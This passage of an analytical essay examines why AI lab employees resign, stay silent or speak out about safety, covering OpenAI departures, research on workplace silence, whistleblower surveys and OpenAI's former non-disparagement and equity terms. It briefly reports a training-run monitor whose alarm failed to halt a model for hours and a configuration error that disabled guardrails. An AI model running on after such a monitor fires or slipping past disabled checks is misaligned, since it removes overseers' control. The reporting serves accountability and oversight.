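Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew reports that Hitzig objected in *The New York Times* to putting ads in a product to which users had entrusted an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected commercial pressure to weaken these promises. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) grouped that week's departures as warnings of rising danger, but Hitzig was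 objecting to a business model, and Sharma's objection was less specific.

Caitlin Kalinowski also left OpenAI in 2026, amid the company's deal with the Pentagon. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* reports that she left without acrimony and expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team. A polite farewell is therefore weak evidence that an employee had no objections.

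David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in October 2026 is the most informative because of the safety work he had done there. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He explained his decision in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in *The Atlantic*. OpenAI releases systems and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

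In extracts published in Bloomberg's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and said they tried to make good choices. But he thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

The most detailed paraphrase of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), is in Chinese and sensational in tone, but it adds some concrete complaints. As far as Robinson knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. A monitoring system once raised an alarm about a model in training, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Robinson thought staff were too rushed to consider major changes, and concluded that the pressure for safety had to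 come from outside the company.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This is compatible with Robinson's criticism, because a company can pause for the dangers it notices and still be careless about others. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

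### Which accounts describe moral distress

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Fortune reported that the team never got it.

| Account | Closest type | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malone-Gawu's practitioners | Constraint | Deadlines and budgets competed with work they thought necessary |
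| Robinson | Constraint | He wanted more careful planning than the pace of launches allowed |
| Vaast's developers | Uncertainty | They faced reasonable arguments for opposing choices |
| Sharma | Complicity | He saw the failure to act on values in himself as well as in the company |
| Leike | Betrayal | The company put products ahead of safety after promising his team resources |
| Hitzig | Betrayal, expected but not yet real | Hitzig thought OpenAI would break its promises to users |

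Mills's sources fit several categories at once. A researcher who thinks training should stop but whose company continues it faces constraint, while one who can't tell whether the problem is fixable faces uncertainty. Those who expect executives to put profits first fear a betrayal that may not happen.

Robinson's case comes closest to Jameton's definition in terms of cause, because he was confident about what OpenAI should do and thought its way of working made that nearly impossible. But the complaint Reuters and Bloomberg quote is about a whole culture, whereas the nurse Brown and Solbakk describe has to carry out one physician's order for one patient. Robinson's case would fit much better if he had had to sign a safety report he thought misleading, but neither outlet quotes him as saying he did.

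Sharma's account fits Campbell, Ulrich and Grady's broad definition of moral distress, which covers distress about one's own involvement. Under the narrow definition, it would count only if the pressures he described had kept him from doing something he thought right. Leike complained of something similar to the betrayal by a legitimate authority in Shay's account of moral injury. But moral injury also means lasting harm, which a resignation statement can't establish.

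Fear of a catastrophe becomes moral distress when it concerns the employee's own role, for example when someone helps train a model they think nobody should train. The fear alone is not enough, because someone with no connection to AI can have it too. Most of the public statements are about the danger and contain little about the writers' own role. The writers wanted to change what companies do, and had no particular reason to describe their own state of mind.

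### Employees who stay

Some employees stay even though they share the safety fears of colleagues who resign. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote "Jacob is correct here" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also mentions the familiar argument that a less careful rival would otherwise develop advanced AI first. Acting on that argument has the drawback of adding companies to the race, as happened when former OpenAI researchers who cited governance concerns founded Anthropic (ABC15).

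Whether a particular employee should stay depends on whether their own work makes a difference, even if the argument is right about the company. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, gives a reason of this kind in *Openness on OpenAI*. He was on a two-year leave at OpenAI when Sutskever and Leike left in 2024, and he decided to spend the remaining months doing his best for AI safety. One aim was to bring watermarking, a hidden signal that identifies AI-generated text, closer to deployment. His case was fairly easy because his leave was due to end that summer anyway and he had a definite project. The judgement is harder for someone who stays indefinitely in the hope of being useful later.

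Employees who say in their own words that their lab handles the risks well are harder to find. Most such statements come from companies and executives. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI, by contrast, slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. A satisfied employee could reasonably cite that decision as evidence that the framework works.

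Anthropic's conclusion depends on whether the safeguards work as written. The alarm in Robinson's essay was a safeguard that did not. According to 新智元, Anthropic has also admitted that a configuration error once switched off its guardrails.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended continued training on different grounds. He wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone could accept his argument that stopping also has dangers and still think the present risks are serious.

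### Why leavers are over-represented

When leaving a lab makes people more likely to speak, public accounts of safety disagreements overrepresent employees who resigned. In an invented example, a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are seriously worried about safety. Twenty of the worried employees resign, and five of them explain why in public. Of the 180 who stay, two speak publicly. The public then hears from five leavers and two stayers, although 90% of the worried employees stayed. It probably hears nothing from the 800 who aren't worried, because an employee's satisfaction with the company's precautions isn't newsworthy.

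Former employees are plausibly overrepresented in public accounts of safety disagreements, because they can no longer lose the job and their resignations give journalists an event to report. Current employees more often speak anonymously, as in Mills's article. Some have signed open letters, but these only partly correct the imbalance, since the signers are also self-selected.

Public testimony doesn't represent everyone who leaves either. Fortune's 2024 article lists eight researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, among the departures that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo said had decimated the company's AGI safety staff, but the list doesn't show why each person left. People who explain their departures in national publications are probably more senior than most and more used to writing for the public; Robinson's job, for example, had been overseeing safety reports.

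Money may also affect who speaks. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they held and how much they had sold. The commenters suspected that people act on principle only once they are rich. Wealth may well make it easier to speak, but former employees who still hold shares have a financial reason to stay quiet, so it isn't obvious whether money makes people more or less likely to speak.

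All of this matters more for estimating how many employees are distressed than for judging a specific allegation. If Robinson is right that an alarm failed to stop a training run, OpenAI's logs should contain evidence of this, regardless of how many of his former colleagues share his view of the culture.

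## Why employees keep safety concerns to themselves

Organisational researchers define silence as withholding a concern from someone who could act on it. They would not call an employee silent for telling a manager but saying nothing in public. People can complain to their friends often and still be silent in this sense. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine a chief executive with no clothes, whose employees whisper about it in private while only the foolish or naive mention it in public.

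Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 employees when they had held back a concern and why. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who worked in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four of the 40 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, according to Psych Safety's summary of the study, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about concerns over the competence of a colleague or supervisor.

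The study covered only forty MBA students, so it can't show how common silence is among employees in general. Its "at least once" measure could also include someone who speaks up every week. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful, because each calls for a different remedy.

### Fear of punishment

Employees most often told Milliken and colleagues that they kept quiet because they feared being labelled negatively and damaging valued relationships as a result. A law against dismissing whistleblowers does little to ease this fear, because colleagues can decide someone is a nuisance without breaking it.

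Amy Edmondson's research on psychological safety deals with the same fear within teams. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors.

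An earlier study by Edmondson shows why silence is hard to measure. Edmondson compared medication errors across eight hospital units, expecting the better-led units to have fewer. Instead, they had higher rates of detected errors, which Edmondson attributed to their nurses being more willing to report them. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a lab with few safety complaints has few safety problems.

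Feeling powerless also keeps people quiet. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. People who felt they had little power kept more to themselves, but according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, the effect was much weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input.

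### Belief that speaking up is useless

Some people stay silent because they expect nothing to change, and this can happen even when they have nothing to fear from speaking up. Futility was the third most common reason for silence in the 2003 interviews, and one employee quoted by NYU Stern thought that commenting on an issue "was unlikely to change anything".

*Silence Kills* (2005), a study of more than 1,700 American healthcare workers, suggests that hospital staff often keep quiet because they doubt that speaking up will help. It found that 84% of physicians and 62% of nurses and other clinical staff had seen colleagues take shortcuts that could endanger patients. Fewer than one in ten staff fully discussed concerns like these with the colleague involved. The main obstacles were not knowing how to have the conversation, thinking it was someone else's job, and doubting that it would do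 any good. The consultancy behind the study, VitalSmarts, sold training in difficult conversations, so it had an interest in finding that people avoid them.

The evaluation engineer in the earlier example would probably come to see objecting as futile through experience. If nobody explained why the launch went ahead, the engineer has little reason to spend an afternoon writing up the next objection.

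### Doubt about one's own judgement

A person who isn't sure that something is wrong may wait for someone better placed to say so. In an experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a caller posing as a doctor they didn't know phoned nurses on 22 hospital wards and told them to give a patient twice the maximum daily dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them.

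In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and allowed them to talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. This suggests that people are much more willing to challenge an order when they have relevant knowledge and can get a second opinion, though several conditions changed at once, so the comparison can't show which one mattered most.

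Other people's calm can also be misleading. Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when two people working for the experimenters sat with them and ignored the smoke. An engineer who sees a worrying result and watches senior colleagues carry on as usual is in a similar position. The colleagues may know of a safeguard, or they may be taking the engineer's own outward calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

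Employees are sometimes right to doubt their own concerns. An engineer may have misread a result, for example, so the aim should be to help people check their concerns rather than to make them more confident.

### Loyalty to colleagues

Reporting a problem often means reporting a person. Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013) that people who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to blow the whistle. Writing a short essay in favour of fairness also made participants more willing to do so than writing one in favour of loyalty did. Participants were mostly responding to hypothetical cases, where they risked nothing by saying they would report.

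In 2006, the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team asked a similar question of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Loyalty is presumably stronger in combat units than in an office, because soldiers depend on one another to survive, but harming a noncombatant is also far worse than skipping a test.

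Employees of an AI lab may be loyal to the company and its mission. Karl Koch, who founded a nonprofit for AI whistleblowers, said in an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*) that most insiders with safety concerns have a good relationship with their employer. Contacting a whistleblower lawyer feels to them like an extreme escalation, so they don't get advice when it would be most useful.

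### Diffusion of responsibility

When many people know about a problem, each may leave it to the others. In another experiment by Darley and Latané, participants talked over an intercom and heard one of the group apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

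*The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) applied the bystander effect to work, with a field study and two experiments. Employees were less likely to raise an issue when they thought their colleagues also knew about it. This could explain how a whole evaluation team can know that a test is too short, yet nobody tells the person who approves the launch.

### Unspoken rules

James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They began with interviews of nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company and then tested the beliefs in further studies. They identified five:

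- The boss will take criticism of a project or procedure personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

These beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other known causes. People also seem to bring them from earlier jobs, so a manager who has never punished anyone may still have a silent team.

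The rule about solid data is a particular problem for AI safety. An engineer who complains that a test was too short can't produce the result a longer test would have given.

Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, broke the rule against going over people's heads when he took his concerns to OpenAI's board. He thought the testing programme was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He says the company dropped him from the programme for going to the board, though this is only his account. He also says that speaking up was relatively easy for him because his income and equity were not at stake.

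### What lab insiders told AIWI

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Koch's nonprofit, has collected most of the direct evidence about employees' silence at frontier labs. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that asks labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees and contractors and on an anonymous survey. A large share of interviewees did not know about their company's internal whistleblowing system or did not understand it. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or was a trap that would make their work life harder. One former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report.

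Koch gave the survey's main results in the podcast while it was still open:

- About half of respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks.
- None were confident that a government would understand their concern or act on it.
- 55% did not know of a whistleblowing policy that their company said it had.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

These answers reflect several of the barriers above. One respondent's worry about turning minor issues into major crises is an example of doubt. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. Those consequences resemble the damaged relationships in the 2003 interviews. Koch describes some of the quotations as rephrased, so readers can infer little from their exact wording.

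AIWI's figures come without a sample size, which makes them hard to use. If 20 randomly chosen employees had answered, the margin of error on 55% would be about 22 percentage points either way, compared with about seven if 200 had answered. Koch explains that the figure of 170 mentioned in the interview refers to governance researchers AIWI consulted, with "some insiders" in addition, so it doesn't help.

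AIWI recruited respondents by sending dedicated links for each company through its own network, then adding a public call. People who answer a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues and less trusting of their employer, and a larger sample recruited the same way would not fix this. Respondents' ignorance of company policies is harder to explain by recruitment, since people interested in whistleblowing should know more about the policies than most. I therefore put more weight on the finding about awareness than on the ones about trust, though none of these findings gives a reliable percentage for any lab.

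The results also predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so they may be out of date. AIWI has since opened a second survey, developed with Coventry University and approved by the university's ethics board. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI screens them with trivia that only insiders should know and removes contradictory answers. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which may put off the cautious employees it needs to hear from. It has promised a report but appears not to have published any results as of early December 2026.

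*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The 82% covers concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it would include someone who didn't challenge an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than frontier lab staff.

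AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through the press, and insiders did the same in Mills's article. Some of these people may have tried their managers first. Others may have spoken up only outside work, as in Morrison and Milliken's fable.

### Dismissals and leak-tracing at OpenAI

Employees judge the risk of speaking partly by what happens to others. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but they say the company punished them for being outspoken (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". That quotation comes from an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors that sides with the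 researchers (2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't either. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) make this point about an earlier case, in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. They argue that even if nobody can prove a dismissal was retaliation, the remaining staff will take it as a warning. This seems right, and it means that a company can frighten its staff even when it had a good reason to dismiss someone. But the evidence that labs retaliate is thin. When Labenz asked for it, Koch said there was very little data and mostly cited public cases.

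OpenAI has also reportedly used AI to find the sources of leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and emails. It finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

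Identifying the source of a disclosure from a list of people with access would work best when few people had the information. A list of 2,000 employees who could open a document would be little use, but a list of the only nine evaluators who could see a test result would leave few suspects. Labs' need-to-know rules make such short lists more common, and the people on them are often best able to spot a danger.

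A company has legitimate reasons to look for leakers, since a leak can give research secrets to a rival, expose users' data or help someone attack the company's systems. Leaks can also make discussion inside the company less open, because managers who expect their discussions to appear in the press will include fewer people. The reported tool is for tracing leaks, not internal complaints, but an employee who knows that security staff can search Slack may still hesitate to write about a safety concern there.

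Contracts and the law add to the uncertainty. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that Google DeepMind staff in London are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say. OpenAI once tied departing employees' equity to non-disparagement terms. Gantt, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, expects many would-be whistleblowers to stay quiet because they can't tell whether the law permits their disclosure.

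### Which remedy removes which barrier

A remedy can work as intended and still leave an employee silent for another reason.

| Barrier | Remedy that could reduce it | What could still keep the person silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of punishment | Anonymous reporting, enforceable bans on retaliation | The belief that nobody will act |
| Futility | A reply with reasons by a fixed date | Fear of how the manager will take it |
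| Doubt | Confidential advice from an independent expert | Secrecy rules that limit what the expert can see |
| Loyalty | A review of the decision instead of an investigation of a person | A colleague who would still look bad |
| Diffusion of responsibility | A named person who must raise the problem | Pressure on that person |
| Unspoken rules | Written permission to go over a manager's head | Managers who visibly resent it |

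Anonymity is the remedy people ask for most readily, but it offers little protection in a small team, where a detailed complaint about a test identifies one of the few people who ran it. It also doesn't make reporting less futile, and can make it more so, because an investigator who can't ask follow-up questions is more likely to close the case. A system that lets the two sides exchange messages without revealing a name would help with follow-up, but the details of a complaint could still identify the employee.

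Employees who are unsure whether a concern is justified can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without sharing confidential information. This should work for general questions, such as whether a type of test is known to miss certain abilities. It will often fail when the answer depends on the test results.

Asking evaluators directly may help with several barriers at once. Before a launch, a lab could require each evaluator to record whether the testing was adequate and what was missing. The engineer with nine days would then be answering a question instead of starting a dispute, and couldn't assume that a colleague had already raised the problem. But if managers treat every "no" as disloyal, evaluators will learn to write "yes", and the company will have a signed record that nobody objected.

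## What confidentiality and equity agreements let an employee say

An employee who wants to repeat a safety concern outside the company first has to work out what they have already promised. The promises sit in several documents, some of which they may have signed years earlier:

- A confidentiality agreement, signed on joining, forbids sharing non-public information and usually continues after the employee leaves. The company can sue over a test result that ends up in the press.
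- Invention and trade-secret terms, often in the same document, give the company ownership of what the employee makes at work and require them to return files. Keeping one's own notes as evidence may breach them.
- The equity plan says when shares become the employee's and when the company can cancel them, buy them back or block their sale.
- A separation agreement, offered on leaving, trades severance pay or some other benefit for a promise not to sue. Refusing to sign it costs the employee the benefit.
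- A non-disparagement clause, usually inside the separation agreement, forbids criticism of the company.

An employee bound only by a confidentiality agreement can call a launch reckless if they rely on public facts. A non-disparagement clause can forbid such criticism even when the facts are public.

Vague wording also keeps people quiet. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office interviewed specialists from six organisations that deal with workplace disclosures. Most said that unclear or overly broad agreements deter employees even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. Some also mentioned the cost of asking a lawyer. Interviews with six hand-picked organisations can't show how often this happens, but the explanation is plausible.

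### How equity becomes leverage

Labs pay staff partly in equity, which normally vests, meaning that employees earn it gradually, often over four years. Anyone who leaves loses the unvested part. The vested part normally belongs to the employee, but shares in a private company are hard to sell. Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff often depend on tender offers, in which the company lets them sell shares to a buyer at a set price. The company decides when these happen and may decide who takes part. Some equity plans also let the company repurchase vested shares.

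Suppose the evaluation engineer in the earlier example received 8,000 shares vesting evenly over four years, and resigns after two and a half. The last tender offer valued a share at $200. Ignoring tax, the engineer has 5,000 vested shares worth $1 million and gives up 3,000 unvested shares worth $600,000. That $600,000 is the cost of leaving, and the engineer would lose it even by leaving in silence. The cost of speaking afterwards depends on what the equity plan allows:

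| What the company can do to a critic | Result for the engineer | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Keeps and can sell the vested shares | $0 |
| Exclude them from tender offers | Keeps the shares but can't sell them | Nothing at first, but $500,000 if the price halves before they can sell |
| Repurchase the shares at $120 each | Receives $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Cancel the vested shares | Receives nothing | $1 million |

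A threat to cancel shares can deter an employee from speaking even if it is legally weak. If a lawyer gives the company a 10% chance of succeeding, the engineer's expected loss is still $100,000 plus legal fees, and speaking brings no financial gain to offset it. An engineer who speaks while still employed also risks the unvested $600,000, because the company could dismiss them.

### OpenAI's exit terms

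Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a May 2024 Vox article in which Kelsey Piper wrote that the agreement OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it.

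The equity terms did not state the ban on criticism. According to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, they required a departing employee to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity. A general release usually means giving up legal claims against an employer. The release OpenAI then supplied also contained the ban, so even an employee who had read the equity terms carefully on joining would not have expected it. Gizmodo reports that some people had only a week to decide.

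Reports differ on how much money Kokotajlo risked. Gantt gives about $1.7 million, TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* about $2 million, and Sayidali and colleagues "nearly $2 million". The difference may come from rounding, or from estimation, since OpenAI's equity had no public market price. Kokotajlo also said the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Since 85% of $2 million is $1.7 million, someone may have mistaken the family's total wealth for the value of the equity. He does not seem to have lost the money, since OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity.

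Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Vox's first story. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that made these statements harder to believe. The blogger Hasnain quotes Vox's report on a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that told the employee "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep vested units. Altman's signature was reportedly on some of the documents containing the cancellation provisions, but that doesn't prove he knew about them, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Kwon's position is weaker because the letter stated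 the condition plainly.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most past employees from their non-disparagement clauses. The main exception was for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

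Someone released from a non-disparagement agreement could still be unsure what they were allowed to say. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee recalls being free to criticise OpenAI but apparently still barred from revealing that the old agreement had existed. This person asked the company for permission to mention it, and the company agreed.

Some former staff may not have asked. AIWI cites an estimate that the terms had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. The count of five is weak evidence of how many people OpenAI released, since most would have had no reason to announce it. One person who had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees reported that all of them later said OpenAI had released them.

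### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI employees complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) says his law firm filed the complaint and wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July to press for an investigation.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*), which forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against that person. The rule exempts information covered by a lawyer's duties to a client.

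Kohn's letter alleged that the non-disparagement clauses in OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that employees had to keep the agreements secret and give up any whistleblower award. The SEC pays these awards for information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, so a waiver removes one of the few financial reasons to report.

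An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), replied that the company's whistleblower policy protects employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an employee's signed contract may still seem to forbid what the policy allows, and a cautious employee will follow the contract.

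No public enforcement action against OpenAI appears to have followed by early December 2026. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported in July 2024 that Kohn said the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI asking for its revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. His office said at the time that OpenAI had not provided the documents the office had requested in July.

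After January 2025, the SEC settled no case of this kind until May 2026, when it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The SEC may have looked into OpenAI and closed the matter without announcing it, so the lack of a public case does not mean the SEC found OpenAI's agreements lawful.

*In re Foot Locker* (2026) suggests that the complaint against OpenAI was stronger than its apparent outcome. Foot Locker paid $148,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The SEC found a violation even though it knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the clause and of no attempt to enforce it, and even though the company had started removing the clause before the SEC contacted it. OpenAI's main points in its favour were that it never cancelled anyone's equity and that it withdrew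 the terms in May 2024. On the SEC's reasoning in Foot Locker, neither would have ruled out a violation.

But the SEC brings few such cases. GAO counts 11 in fiscal year 2024, a record, and 32 between 2011 and November 2024. The largest penalty was $18 million. GAO notes that the SEC can fine a company but cannot reinstate a dismissed employee.

### What a contract cannot forbid

Rule 21F-17 also applies to private companies. Armstrong Teasdale's *SEC Extends Whistleblower Protection Rules to Private Business Use* describes an enforcement action against one over its standard employee agreements. An employee can contact the SEC without going through the company's lawyers, and can apply anonymously for an award through their own lawyer. The report has to concern securities law, though. The evaluation engineer might have something to report if the lab told investors it had run a test that it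 skipped, but the SEC is probably the wrong agency if the lab ran every test it had promised and the engineer thinks they were too weak.

Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* lists the Defend Trade Secrets Act among the laws cited in the complaint. The Act lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. An employer that leaves this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't recover some damages if it later sues the employee over trade secrets. The Act is broader than the SEC's rule because it covers any kind of lawbreaking, but it doesn't protect reports of a danger that breaks no law.

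The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees below the rank of supervisor when they talk or act together over pay, hours and working conditions. It probably covers engineers who discuss impossible deadlines. It is much less likely to cover a discussion of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because that is a danger to the public rather than a condition of their work.

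None of these laws gives an employee a general right to take confidential safety information to the press. The table applies them to the engineer:

| What the engineer does | Bound by confidentiality only | Also bound by a non-disparagement clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the SEC that the lab misled investors about a test | The contract can't prevent it | The contract can't prevent it |
| Shows a lawyer secret test results, in confidence, to report suspected lawbreaking | Immune under trade-secret law | Immune under trade-secret law |
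| Complains with colleagues about the nine-day deadline | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Tells a journalist the launch was reckless, using only public facts | Allowed | Probably a breach |
| Gives a journalist the test results | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |

The middle column applies to Kokotajlo. He had refused to sign the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he signed when he joined, and he said he was not completely free to speak.

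### The case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to restrict some information. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the company's safeguards. An evaluation report may include methods for getting dangerous instructions out of a model, or details of an unfixed software flaw. An employee who published the report to prove that the danger was real could help people misuse the model or exploit the flaw.

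Insider theft is also a real concern. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device inside toilet paper in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology.

These reasons support keeping particular facts secret, but not banning criticism based on public facts, which reveals nothing to a thief or a rival. The better argument for non-disparagement clauses is that they can end a dispute. A company and a former employee may both prefer to stop attacking each other, and the company may pay for that. This seems reasonable if the employee gets something new in return and can still report dangers to the authorities. OpenAI's old terms didn't meet the first condition, because they offered people equity they had already earned.

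### What exit terms contain now

OpenAI says it has removed non-disparagement terms from its standard departure process. In a 2024 letter to five senators, it promised not to enforce existing ones except in specific cases, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. The senators had also asked, in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, whether the company would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as preventing them from selling equity in tender offers. OpenAI could easily have answered this clearly, but it only repeated that it would not cancel vested equity. Under that promise, a former employee could keep their shares but be unable to sell them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has excluded anyone from a sale for criticising the company.

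In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. The company has since rewritten the policy, so a departing employee should check the current text as well as their own agreement.

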